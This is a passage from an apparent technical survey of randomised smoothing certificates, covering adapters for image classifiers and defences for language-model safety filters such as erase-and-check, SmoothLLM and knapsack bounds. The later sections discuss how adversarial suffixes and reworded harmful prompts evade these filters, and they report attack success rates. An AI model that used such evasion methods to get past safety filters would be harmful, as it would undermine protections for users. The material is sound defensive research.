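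The formula for the radius does not include the rank of a LoRA update, the size of its weights or the activation function of a bottleneck adapter. Merging LoRA into the frozen matrix tightened interval bounds, but here it does not change the radius. It only saves time, which matters when each image needs 100,000 runs. The developer has to sample the votes again after any further training of the adapter.

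Three studies from 2024 tested randomised smoothing with adapters trained on noise, all on image classifiers. Fu and Wang attached several kinds of adapter to a vision transformer. Deng, Hong and colleagues, in *Certifying Adapters*, used LoRA updates for transformers and a second network for convolutional models. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, combined LoRA with a separate model that removes noise. Smoothing for text uses other random changes because Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to tokens.

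### LoRA, prompts and bottleneck adapters compared

Fu and Wang started from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86.6 million weights. The table gives the accuracies they report as certified:

| What they trained | Trained weights | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | ImageNet, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 0.081 million | 98.2% | 94.6% | 61.1% |
| Prompts, 100 vectors per layer | 0.929 million | 96.6% | 87.4% | 38.7% |
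| Bottleneck adapters | 3.39 million | 93.6% | 82.8% | 24.1% |
| The whole model | 86.6 million | 94.0% | 83.6% | 62.4% |

LoRA performed best of the three small modules and was also the smallest. In 12 layers of width 768, rank-2 updates to the query and value matrices have 73,728 weights, and a ten-class output layer brings the total to 81,418. On ImageNet, LoRA came within about a point of retraining the whole model. Changing the rank or the number of prompt vectors made little difference on CIFAR-10. Fu and Wang also found that a single round of training could adapt a model to both a new dataset and noise, with results comparable to two separate rounds.

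The comparison with earlier methods is less convincing. Fu and Wang's table lists results by noise level and gives no radius. Its CIFAR-10 figures for Cohen and colleagues' method are 61%, 43%, 32% and 22%, which Jang and colleagues list as certified accuracies at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Fu and Wang's main claim for CIFAR-10 is a lead of more than 20 points over the best method that removes noise first. They compare their 98.2% with that method's 76.7%, which is a result for radius 0.25.

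If the 98.2% is for radius 0, where certified accuracy is the accuracy of the vote, the earlier method's matching figure is 88.1% and the lead shrinks to 10 points. On ImageNet, LoRA's deficit would then grow from 10 points to 22.

Fu and Wang also report a clean accuracy of 3.9% for the LoRA model on ImageNet. A smoothed classifier's certified accuracy cannot exceed its own accuracy, so this figure presumably describes the adapted model run without noise. If so, the adapter made the model misclassify nearly all ordinary photographs, and the model is useful only when smoothing takes a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of an image.

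For models whose weights are inaccessible, Fu and Wang propose adding a pattern to the image's pixels. A frozen encoder and a small trained decoder compute this pattern from the image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this variant reached 83%, against 60% for an older method that removes the noise with a convolutional network.

Their formula, however, adds the noise after the pattern, so the certified ball surrounds the patterned image, not the original. If a small change in the original changes the pattern a lot, the patterned image can leave the ball. Adding the noise first and computing the pattern from each noisy copy would avoid this, because the pattern would then be part of f.

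### The very high CIFAR-10 results

Deng and colleagues report the largest improvement of the three studies. Their module and the frozen network receive the same noisy image, and a linear output layer classifies the sum of their internal vectors. At radius 2.25 on CIFAR-10, the method certified 43.9% of images, compared with 19.0% for the next best method in their table.

The adapter used for this result consists of the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, not a LoRA update. It is added to a frozen ResNet-110, a 110-layer convolutional network that earlier researchers had already trained for smoothing. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and the ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 has about 1.7 million, so the adapter is several times larger than the model it adapts.

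Deng and colleagues also trained rank-4 LoRA updates for vision transformers that had seen only clean images. The table compares both designs with that of Jang and colleagues, who retrained a whole ViT-B/16 for CIFAR-10 and removed the noise first:

| Design | Certified at radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removal and a retrained ViT-B/16 | 80.3% | 54.5% | 39.9% |
| Frozen ResNet-110 with a ResNet-18 as adapter | 81.2% | 70.4% | 65.1% |
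| Frozen ViT-B/16 with rank-4 LoRA | 97.1% | 94.6% | 92.8% |

Deng and colleagues do not explain this gap, which is large enough to need an explanation. The 43.9% is surprising because certifying a radius of 2.25 requires f to be so accurate on noisy images. With 100,000 copies, the sampling ceiling at σ = 0.5 is a radius of 1.9, so the result at 2.25 must come from their highest noise level, σ = 1. At that level, f must classify at least 98.8% of an image's noisy copies correctly to certify 2.25.

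At σ = 1, Jang and colleagues' larger model, with noise removal, classified 48.1% of images correctly when a simple majority of the noisy copies was enough, and 54.4% when trained with an ordinary loss. Deng and colleagues report 96.8% for their ViT with LoRA at the same noise level. The noise was probably not equally destructive in both cases.

Image resolution may explain the transformer results. CIFAR-10 images have 32 by 32 pixels, while ViT-B/16 usually takes 224 by 224. If the images are enlarged before noise is added, each original pixel becomes 49 pixels with independent noise. Averaging these 49 pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise to one seventh, so σ = 1 does no more damage than σ = 0.14 on the small image.

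The radius shrinks by the same factor, because repeating every pixel 49 times makes any change to the small image seven times as long. A certified radius of 1 on the enlarged image would equal only 0.14 on the original. Cohen and colleagues had observed that high-resolution images tolerate more noise.

This explanation is unconfirmed, but it would also account for why the lead disappears on ImageNet, where the photographs are already large. It fits the 43.9% result less well, because the 110-layer network takes CIFAR-10 images at their original size. Added capacity may contribute to that result, though ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 adapters improved only marginally on ResNet-18. The ImageNet results are a safer basis for judging adapters.

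### Removing the noise first

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a denoiser, a model that removes noise from each copy before the classifier sees it. Salman and colleagues proposed this method, called denoised smoothing, in 2020. The theorem holds for any f, so the denoiser and the classifier together can count as f.

More recent versions use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to reconstruct pictures from noise in steps, each with its own noise level. The developer finds the step whose signal share a satisfies σ² = (1 − a)/a, multiplies the noisy image by √a and runs the model once. For example, σ = 0.5 on pixels between 0 and 1 becomes σ = 1 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, so a = 0.5.

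The denoiser sometimes turns the noisy copy into a convincing picture of something else. Training the classifier on this picture with the original label teaches it a wrong association. Jang and colleagues therefore train only on the denoised copies that the classifier currently labels correctly. If none qualifies, they keep the copy with the highest score for the correct class.

They add a second loss, based on adversarial changes to the denoised copies, only when the classifier labels all copies of an image correctly. When they removed this restriction in a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 1, accuracy fell to 11%, about the level of random guessing. With the restriction and both losses in place, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 23.7%, compared with 17.3% for ordinary training on all denoised copies, but the accuracy of the vote fell from 54.4% to 48.1%.

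On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues trained 0.9 million of the 87 million weights in a ViT-B/16, or about 1%. Most of these, 769,000, are in the output layer for 1,000 classes. The adapter weights, which are rank-4 updates to the query and value matrices, number about 147,000. The denoiser stays frozen, but it has 552 million weights, six times as many as the classifier, and every noisy copy has to pass through both.

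The table combines their results with those of Cohen and colleagues and Deng and colleagues. It also includes an unadapted classifier behind the same diffusion denoiser, from Carlini and colleagues, and DMAE, a vision transformer that its developers first trained to reconstruct noisy images:

| ImageNet classifier | Weights in the classifier | Diffusion denoiser | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
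|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 26 million | no | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| BEiT-large, not adapted (Carlini and colleagues) | 305 million | yes | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| ViT-B with rank-4 LoRA (Deng and colleagues) | 87 million | no | 71.8% | 53.6% | 34.2% |
| ViT-B with rank-4 LoRA (Jang and colleagues) | 87 million | yes | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| ViT-L with rank-4 LoRA (Deng and colleagues) | 305 million | no | 75.4% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
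| ViT-L trained as DMAE | 304 million | no | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% |

Jang and colleagues emphasise the increase in certified accuracy from 29.5% to 39.4% at radius 2. This increase cannot be attributed to the adapter alone, because the two classifiers also differ in design and pre-training. Theirs was pre-trained on two billion captioned images. They describe their method as the best at every radius, but they do not compare it with DMAE, which reached 41.5% at radius 2 with a larger classifier and no denoiser.

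The two ViT-B rows with LoRA come closest to showing what a denoiser adds to an adapter. The versions with and without a denoiser are almost equal at radius 0.5, but the one with a denoiser is five to seven points ahead at the larger radii. Deng and colleagues certified 500 images and Jang and colleagues 1,000, so a gap of five points is only about twice the sampling error. The training losses also differ.

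Even so, both studies certify far more images than the Lipschitz networks in the previous section. At radius 1, a frozen ViT-B with LoRA certified 54% to 60% of ImageNet images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. But LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its certificates have no chance of error. Both adapter studies used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, and Jang and colleagues describe this sampling as the remaining bottleneck.

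### Choosing the noise for each image

Standard smoothing uses one noise level for all images, and an adapter works best at the level it was trained on. In Deng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, an adapter trained at σ = 0.25 reached 75.8% at that level but only 0.2% at σ = 1. Their ensemble of three adapters, each trained at a different level, reached 73.3%, 62.8% and 41.7% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, while single adapters trained at those levels reached 75.8%, 65.5% and 46.0%.

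Deng and colleagues recommend the ensemble when the noise level is unknown. In randomised smoothing, however, the developer chooses the noise level, so it is simpler to load the adapter for that level.

Choosing the noise level for each image would be better, since some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and others do not, but the theorem assumes that σ is constant throughout the certified ball. If σ depended on the input, an attacker could change the image in a way that also changes σ, and the votes taken at the old noise level would no longer apply.

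In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the noise level σ only needs to be constant near the input. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ from a set of permitted levels, and its certificate guarantees that the choice does not change within some radius. The image classifier's vote at that noise level gives a second radius, and the final certified radius is the smaller of the two. For example, if the noise level is guaranteed not to change within 0.9 and the class within 1.2, the certified radius is 0.9. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half of the total 0.1%.

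To train the second classifier, Sun and colleagues estimate the radius that each noise level would give for every training image. Choosing the wrong level lowers the radius by only 0.1 for an image with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at the three levels, but from 1.6 to 0 for an image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0. The training labels therefore give each level a weight that rises with its radius. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1, about 60% longer.

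The ImageNet results show what the method gains and what it gives up. The fixed-noise rows use a diffusion denoiser and a classifier without further training. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, also chooses the noise for each image:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
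| Always 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 or 1, Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.5 or 1, dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zero in the first row comes from the sampling ceiling, since 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.6. Dual smoothing avoids this drop to zero and scores at most about four points below the lower noise level at the other radii. It beats Multiscale at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5 but does much worse at radius 2, partly because no image it assigns to σ = 0.5 can be certified at that radius, however clear the vote.

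The theorem behind dual smoothing permits a different image classifier at each noise level. Sun and colleagues switched between complete models, rather than adapters, with each model suited to one level. A frozen model with one small adapter per level would need much less storage, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest that such adapters perform well at their own level. Sun and colleagues did not test that combination.

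## Certificates against changed words and tokens

Smoothing also works for text if the developer randomly hides, deletes or replaces tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. The certified radius is then a number of changed tokens. Researchers first used this method on film reviews and news articles, and more recently on filters that stop language models from answering harmful requests.

### Hiding most of the tokens

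Zeng and colleagues introduced masking for text in 2021, following a method that Levine and Feizi had designed for image pixels. Each copy of an n-token text keeps k randomly chosen tokens and has a mask symbol in all other positions.

Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. To compare the two texts, choose the same k positions in both. If these positions miss all d changed tokens, the masked copies are identical, so the classifier gives both the same answer. This happens with probability

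ρ = C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions from n. In the remaining cases, which have probability Δ = 1 − ρ, the classifier may answer differently. The vote share of any class therefore changes by at most Δ. With two classes, the answer cannot change if the winner's share is above ½ + Δ. With more classes, the winner can lose Δ while a rival gains Δ, so the winner's lead must exceed 2Δ.

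If n = 50, d = 3 and each copy keeps five tokens, ρ is 45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 = 0.724. Δ is then 0.276, so the vote must exceed 77.6%. If each copy keeps 25 tokens, Δ rises to 0.883 and no vote is high enough.

For a single changed token, Δ is simply k/n, so keeping half the text or more rules out any certificate for a majority vote. Below that point, the developer has to trade context for certified changes:

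| Tokens kept out of 50 | Vote to exceed for one change | Changes certified by a 90% vote | Changes certified by a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | 54% | 11 | 14 |
| 5 | 60% | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 70% | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first rows are of little practical use, because a classifier can rarely classify a text from one or two words. Longer texts make this easier, because more tokens can be kept at about the same Δ. With 20 tokens kept out of 200, Δ for three changes is 0.272, almost the same as with five out of 50. An adapter trained on masked texts can raise the vote, as it does for noisy images.

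This bound is the best possible without further knowledge of the classifier, because a classifier that changes its answer whenever its input contains a replaced token loses exactly Δ. The bound also requires no list of permitted synonyms, unlike the IBP certificates for word substitution.

### Deleting tokens to cover insertions

Masking covers only replaced tokens. An inserted token shifts all later positions, so the masked copies no longer match those of the original text. Deletion smoothing removes each token with probability ψ instead of masking it, which lets texts of different lengths produce the same copy. If an attacker inserts one token, the random deletion removes it with probability ψ, and the copies without it look exactly like copies of the original.

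Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, base their proof on the longest sequence of tokens that the original and changed texts contain in the same order. When the deletion probability ψ is constant, a vote share of p stays at least ψᵈp after d insertions and at least p − (1 − ψᵈ) after d replacements. With ψ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the guaranteed share is about 69% after three insertions, 68% after three replacements and 93% after three deletions.

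AdaptDel makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. For example, a rule that keeps 20 tokens on average would delete 60% of a 50-token text and 90% of a 200-token text. With a unanimous vote, that would certify one replacement in the shorter text and six in the longer one. But an attacker who adds or removes tokens also changes the deletion rate, so the certificate has to cover every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements within the radius, using the rate for each resulting length.

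Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report that, on four language tasks, the median number of texts a certificate covers is up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than with earlier certificates. This number grows very quickly with the radius. In a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, increasing the radius from five replacements to six multiplies the number of covered texts by about 1.6 million. At that rate, 30 orders of magnitude would correspond to about five more edits.

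### Erase-and-check for harmful prompts

A safety filter mainly needs protection against harmful prompts made to look harmless, because attackers have little reason to do the opposite. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use this asymmetry in erase-and-check, a method that needs no vote. To guard against added suffixes, the filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. The system treats the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

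Suppose an attacker appends 12 tokens to a harmful prompt. One of the versions the filter checks has exactly those 12 tokens erased, so it is the original prompt. If the filter labels the original as harmful, the system also flags the longer prompt, whatever the 12 tokens are.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, this was 92% when Kumar and colleagues prompted the language model Llama 2 to act as the filter. It was 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on examples from the same collection. The rate stays the same for every suffix of up to d tokens, but the number of checks grows with d. It grows much faster if the attacker can also place tokens elsewhere, as this calculation for a 50-token prompt shows:

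| Where the attacker adds tokens | Checks for up to 3 tokens | Checks for up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 148 | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20,876 | about 114 trillion |

Every extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt. If that chance were 0.1% per check and the checks were independent, 21 checks would flag 2% of harmless prompts and 811 checks would flag 56%. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, Kumar and colleagues measured false-flag rates of 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT, which they had also trained on shortened harmless prompts.

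*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in accuracy with erase-and-check. On a benchmark that measures how well a language model follows precise instructions, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 19.3% with Vicuna and from 63.2% to 47.2% with GPT-3.5.

The certificate covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords the harmful request itself, the filter may not recognise any of the erased versions as harmful.

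### The knapsack bound

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, work out how far a vote can fall for any kind of random change. They treat this as a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability when the input is the original text, and whose value is its probability when the input is the attacked text. The worst classifier that fits an observed vote p fills a knapsack of capacity p with the lowest possible total value. Adding items in order of value per unit of weight, starting with the lowest, gives this classifier.

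Suppose the noise replaces each token with probability 0.6, the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the attacker changes one token. Copies fall into three groups, according to which token appears at the changed position:

| Token in the noisy copy | Weight | Value | Share that the worst classifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original token | 0.4 | 0.2 | all |
| Either of the two other tokens | 0.4 | 0.4 | all |
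| The attacker's token | 0.2 | 0.4 | half |

If the vote was 90%, the accepted weights add up to 0.9 and the accepted values to 0.8, so the attacker cannot push the vote below 80%. Masking each token with probability 0.6 would guarantee only 50%. But Chen and colleagues prove that the advantage of random replacement disappears as the vocabulary grows, and real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens. A classifier that can only answer yes or no cannot accept part of an item, and solving the problem with whole items only can give a higher bound.

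They apply the bound to a safety detector, a language model prompted to judge whether a request is harmful. The certificate covers only this judgement, not the answers a model writes. Their theory also allows certificates for answers, but they say the resulting bound may not be practical.

The certificates on AdvBench covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens with GPT-4o as the detector and random replacement as the noise. The average certified length against added suffixes was 6.41 tokens. Both results are attributed to GPT-4o in the paper's abstract, but the table of suffix results lists Llama-3-8B.

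The average of 2.02 is close to the limit of what any detector should achieve, which Chen and colleagues estimate from human judgement to be 2.12 for these prompts. There is a limit because changing one token can turn a question about making a bomb into one about making a cake, and a good detector should then change its classification. On datasets with longer requests, the certificates fall further below the limit.

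### Why these detectors need a low alarm threshold

A majority vote could not certify these radii. In the tests with changed tokens, the noise affected each token with probability 0.1. Masking noise therefore hides both of two changed tokens in only 1% of copies, so the guaranteed vote for harm after such an attack is at most 1%. GPT-4o's average certified radius with masking was 2.00 tokens, so the detector must have reported harm when 1% or fewer of the copies were classified as harmful.

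For suffixes, the noise probability was 0.25 and the average certificate with masking covered 6.57 tokens, so some prompts had certificates for at least seven tokens. For those prompts, the guaranteed vote is at most 0.25⁷, or one copy in 16,384.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, also use a low threshold to certify "unsafe" verdicts, noting that it gives larger radii but accepts weaker evidence. A low threshold makes sense when missing an attack is worse than a false alarm, but it also means that a harmless prompt triggers an alarm if even a tiny share of its noisy copies looks harmful. Chen and colleagues worded the detector's instructions so that it raised no false alarms on normal requests from several datasets. A deployed system would also need tens of thousands of copies per prompt to detect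 a share of "unsafe" votes as small as one in 16,384.

Attacks give an upper bound on robustness. Using 20-token suffixes, a strengthened attack by Chen and colleagues reduced the robustness of most deterministic defences to zero on three small language models. Defences that randomly mask or replace tokens kept robustness at 80% to 88%. Chen and colleagues consider these figures far too optimistic, because the randomness disrupts the attack's search and 20 extra tokens can change what a prompt asks for. The true limit for the randomised defences could lie anywhere between the certified six or seven tokens and a length at which attacks succeed.

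### Text and images together

Some filters judge a text and an image together, and the combination can be harmful even when each part is harmless. Delattre and colleagues show that certifying each part separately is not enough, because an attacker can change both at once.

Suppose 95% of a filter's votes are "unsafe" when it keeps five of 50 text tokens and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image. Changing three tokens leaves the "unsafe" vote at 67% or more, and an image change of length σ leaves it at 74% or more. Both are above one half, so the decision is certified against either change alone. A joint calculation gives a worst case of 49.6% for the two changes together, which is below one half, so the decision is not certified against both. Applying the text bound and then the image bound is also sound, but it guarantees only 29%.

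### Masking with a LoRA adapter

Among the text defences here, the one in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapter. The defence always keeps the system prompt and chat template, but hides a random part of the user's text by preventing the model from attending to those tokens. The adapter is a rank-64 LoRA update for Llama-3-8B, trained to recognise harmful requests from these incomplete prompts.

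Their proof is the masking proof from the start of this section, and it correctly requires a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ). Their theorem and their algorithm, however, use the condition

lead > 1 − 2ρ

which is lower by 1. With two classes, the correct condition is a vote above ½ + Δ, while the printed one accepts any vote above Δ. For 25 of 50 tokens kept and three changed, a vote of 90% would pass the printed test, although an attacker could reduce it to less than 2%. The printed condition guarantees only that some of the copies still vote for the original verdict, and the system decides by majority.

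The next table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius that the correct condition allows for a unanimous vote. MMLU is a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Share of tokens kept | Largest radius by the proof | Median radius reported | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
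| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 68.3% |

The paper recommends keeping 70%, but the proof certifies nothing at that rate. Some of the radii fail even the condition printed in the paper. For example, at 70%, a radius of 8 needs a vote above 99.9934%, but the 100,000 copies used cannot establish more than 99.9931% at the paper's confidence level, even if all of them agree.

The proof also assumes that the original and attacked texts have the same length, so it does not cover insertions or deletions, although the paper's description of the attacker includes both.

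The defence may still work well in practice. With 70% of the tokens kept, the success rate of one strong automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The higher figure is for the original model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the LoRA training from that of the masking. The effect on benign accuracy is also unclear, because another table in the paper gives 94.1% at this setting, and the paper names MMLU as the test for that figure too.

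### When rewriting steps keep the proof valid

Texts full of gaps are hard to classify, so several methods repair each masked copy before the vote. The proof still holds as long as the repair step takes only the masked copy as input, because identical copies then lead to the same distribution of answers. The repair step and the classifier can be treated as a single classifier, like a denoiser and classifier for images. A language model can therefore fill the gaps or paraphrase the copy without invalidating the proof, even if it changes the meaning, because bad repairs only lower the correct label's share of the vote.

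Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, take a different route. They first ask a language model to remove unimportant words. For each copy, they keep some of the remaining words and replace the others with synonyms. They then group the copies by meaning, discard all but the largest group and count the votes within it. On GPT-3.5, this gave larger average radii than two earlier methods:

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | News (AG News) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
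|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Masking, with gaps filled by a language model | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The masking proof does not support these larger radii. It requires the two copies to be identical when the changed word is hidden, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "good" to "awful", one copy may contain "fine" and the other "dreadful". A proof could use the overlap between the two words' synonym lists, but it would need a different formula.

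Grouping can also inflate the certificate by raising the winning label's share of the vote. Suppose 700 of 1,000 copies vote "positive", and the method discards 50 of these and 200 of the others. The positive share rises from 70% to 87%. With five of 50 tokens kept, and ignoring sampling error, the masking formula would then certify four changes instead of two. But an attacked text may produce a different largest group, and the proof does not limit how far the vote within that group can shift. The usual confidence interval also assumes independent copies, but whether each copy is kept depends on all the others.

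Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how reliably the replacements preserve meaning. For an arbitrary classifier, only γ = 1 is sound, because a classifier that reacts to every replaced token loses the full Δ. Using a smaller γ requires a proof about the particular model and its replacements.

Finally, the radius is calculated for the shortened text. Changing one word in the original could alter which words the language model removes, and so change several words in the shortened text.

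CluCERT still made attacks less successful. On film reviews, one standard attack succeeded against 41.3% of inputs with CluCERT and 52.3% with plain masking. CluCERT was also 6.8 times as fast as the method that fills the gaps with a language model. These measurements support CluCERT as a practical defence, but its certified radii need a new proof.

### Guarantees that assume how attacks fail

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, randomly changes a share of the characters in several copies of a prompt. It runs the language model on each copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. Its guarantee assumes that an attacker's suffix stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. Given that assumption, the guarantee is calculated from how often random changes hit the suffix in k or more places.

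Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop to zero at any clear threshold. They therefore assume instead that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after at least k characters change.

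In one example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters. There is an 86% chance that at least eight of these are in the suffix. If k is 8 and ε is 0.05, a single copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.82, and a vote over ten copies succeeds at least 99.6% of the time. If ε were 0.5, the lower bound for the vote would be only 45%.

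The guarantee therefore holds only if the estimate of ε, which comes from known attacks, is accurate. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. The calculation doesn't rule out that a new attack designed to survive random changes could have a much larger ε. The knapsack bound applies to the same kind of character noise but needs no assumptions about attacks. For a GPT-4o safety detector, it certified robustness to an average of 3.84 changed characters.

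Disrupt-and-Rectify, the defence that Lin and colleagues propose, randomly changes characters and words in each copy. It then repairs the copy with a step such as a spelling check, a summary or a paraphrase. Their theorem concerns α, the probability that the model refuses a single processed copy of a given attack prompt. A majority of N copies refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

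ε is the permitted failure rate of the vote. With ten copies and ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.887. With two copies, which they test as a faster setting, α would have to be at least 1.37, which is impossible, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that setting.

This result shows that voting makes a likely refusal more reliable. It contains no perturbation set, and does not limit how far a new attack can lower α. Lin and colleagues try to close the gap by assuming that α rises with the share q of changed text according to

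α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq

where they call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant gives α(0) + Lq as an upper limit. The lower limit that they need is a separate assumption about how attacks fail, much like the one behind SmoothLLM.

The repair step does not prevent a proof, because it processes each copy separately. A knapsack calculation for the random changes could provide a certificate, but probably for only a few edits. In tests with an attack that Lin and colleagues adapted to each defence, the success rate against Disrupt-and-Rectify was 22% on Vicuna and 16% on GPT-3.5, compared with 60% and 40% against SmoothLLM. The rates against erase-and-check were lower, at 12% and 10%, but its certificate does not cover the reworded prompts that this attack produces.

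## Certifying one component of a language model

A guardrail classifier usually ends in a single linear layer, called the head, which turns the transformer's last hidden vector into a harm score. Bounds through a whole transformer are loose, but because the head is linear, a verifier can compute its exact worst case over a box of hidden vectors with one sum.

### The worst corner of a box

For a hidden vector x with d coordinates, the head computes

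f(x) = σ(w·x + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier flags a prompt if f(x) is above a threshold τ. Suppose each coordinate x_i can lie anywhere between l_i and u_i. The sigmoid rises with its input, so the lowest score occurs where w·x + b is lowest. As in IBP's rule for a single linear layer, each coordinate takes whichever end of its interval pushes the sum down, so the minimum is

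z_min = b + Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i)

A box in 4,096 dimensions has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners, but finding the one with the lowest logit, z_min, takes only 8,192 multiplications. If σ(z_min) is above τ, the head flags every vector in the box. Otherwise, that corner is a counterexample, so the test is always correct for the box.

With w = (2, −1), b = 0, τ = 0.5 and both coordinates between 1 and 3, the worst corner of the box is (1, 3). The sum there is 2 − 3 = −1 and the score is 0.27, which is below τ, so the box fails. If the known harmful vectors all lie on the diagonal from (1, 1) to (3, 3), their sums range from 1 to 3 and their scores are at least 0.73. A narrow box along that diagonal would exclude (1, 3) and pass.

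Kezins and colleagues therefore rotate each box to follow the directions in which the harmful vectors vary most, and rotate the head's weights the same way, which keeps the result exact. The construction comes from Casadio and colleagues, who drew rotated boxes around sentences and their rewordings. They found that regions built from rewordings were easier to verify than cubes around single sentences and captured more unseen rewordings.

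### Counterexamples in three guardrail classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained guardrail classifiers from three language models. They retrained all the weights of BERT and GPT-2, but adapted Llama-3.1-8B with rank-16 LoRA updates to its linear layers. They then collected the last hidden vectors for 10,000 toxic examples and enclosed them either in a single box or in one box per cluster of similar vectors.

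They tested each classifier at two thresholds, one that balanced missed attacks against false alarms and one low enough to flag all 100 harmful examples in a test set. All three classifiers failed at both thresholds, whether they used one box or several. For the classifiers with several boxes, the paper gives one result for all the boxes together, so some individual boxes may have passed.

Ordinary testing is enough to show that the single boxes fail. When Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the same 10,000 examples, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below every threshold. A single box contains all the examples, including those the classifier misses, so it can't pass. The misses are real failures, and one is a list of stereotypes about women. With several boxes, the clustering may have left out the missed examples as outliers, so this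 reasoning may not apply. Removing the missed examples before drawing the boxes would show whether the formula finds anything that testing does not.

The boxes also separated harmful text from harmless text poorly. Kezins and colleagues fitted boxes to 9,900 toxic examples and tested them on 100 other toxic examples and 100 harmless ones. The single GPT-2 box contained 83% of the toxic examples, but its precision was 56%, so about 65 of the harmless examples must have been inside too. A good classifier should give those examples a low score, so a counterexample in this box may be a harmless text that the classifier handles correctly.

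Casadio and colleagues warn of the same problem, which they call "embedding error". In their example, a language model rephrased a question about whether the user was talking to a human as one about whether the listener enjoys conversation. A verified region that contained both questions would guarantee the wrong answer for the second.

The single Llama box had the opposite problem, capturing only 23% of the held-out toxic examples. Even if the box had passed verification, the certificate would not have covered the other 77%. Using several boxes raised the share captured to at most 28%, but precision fell from 89% to about 64%.

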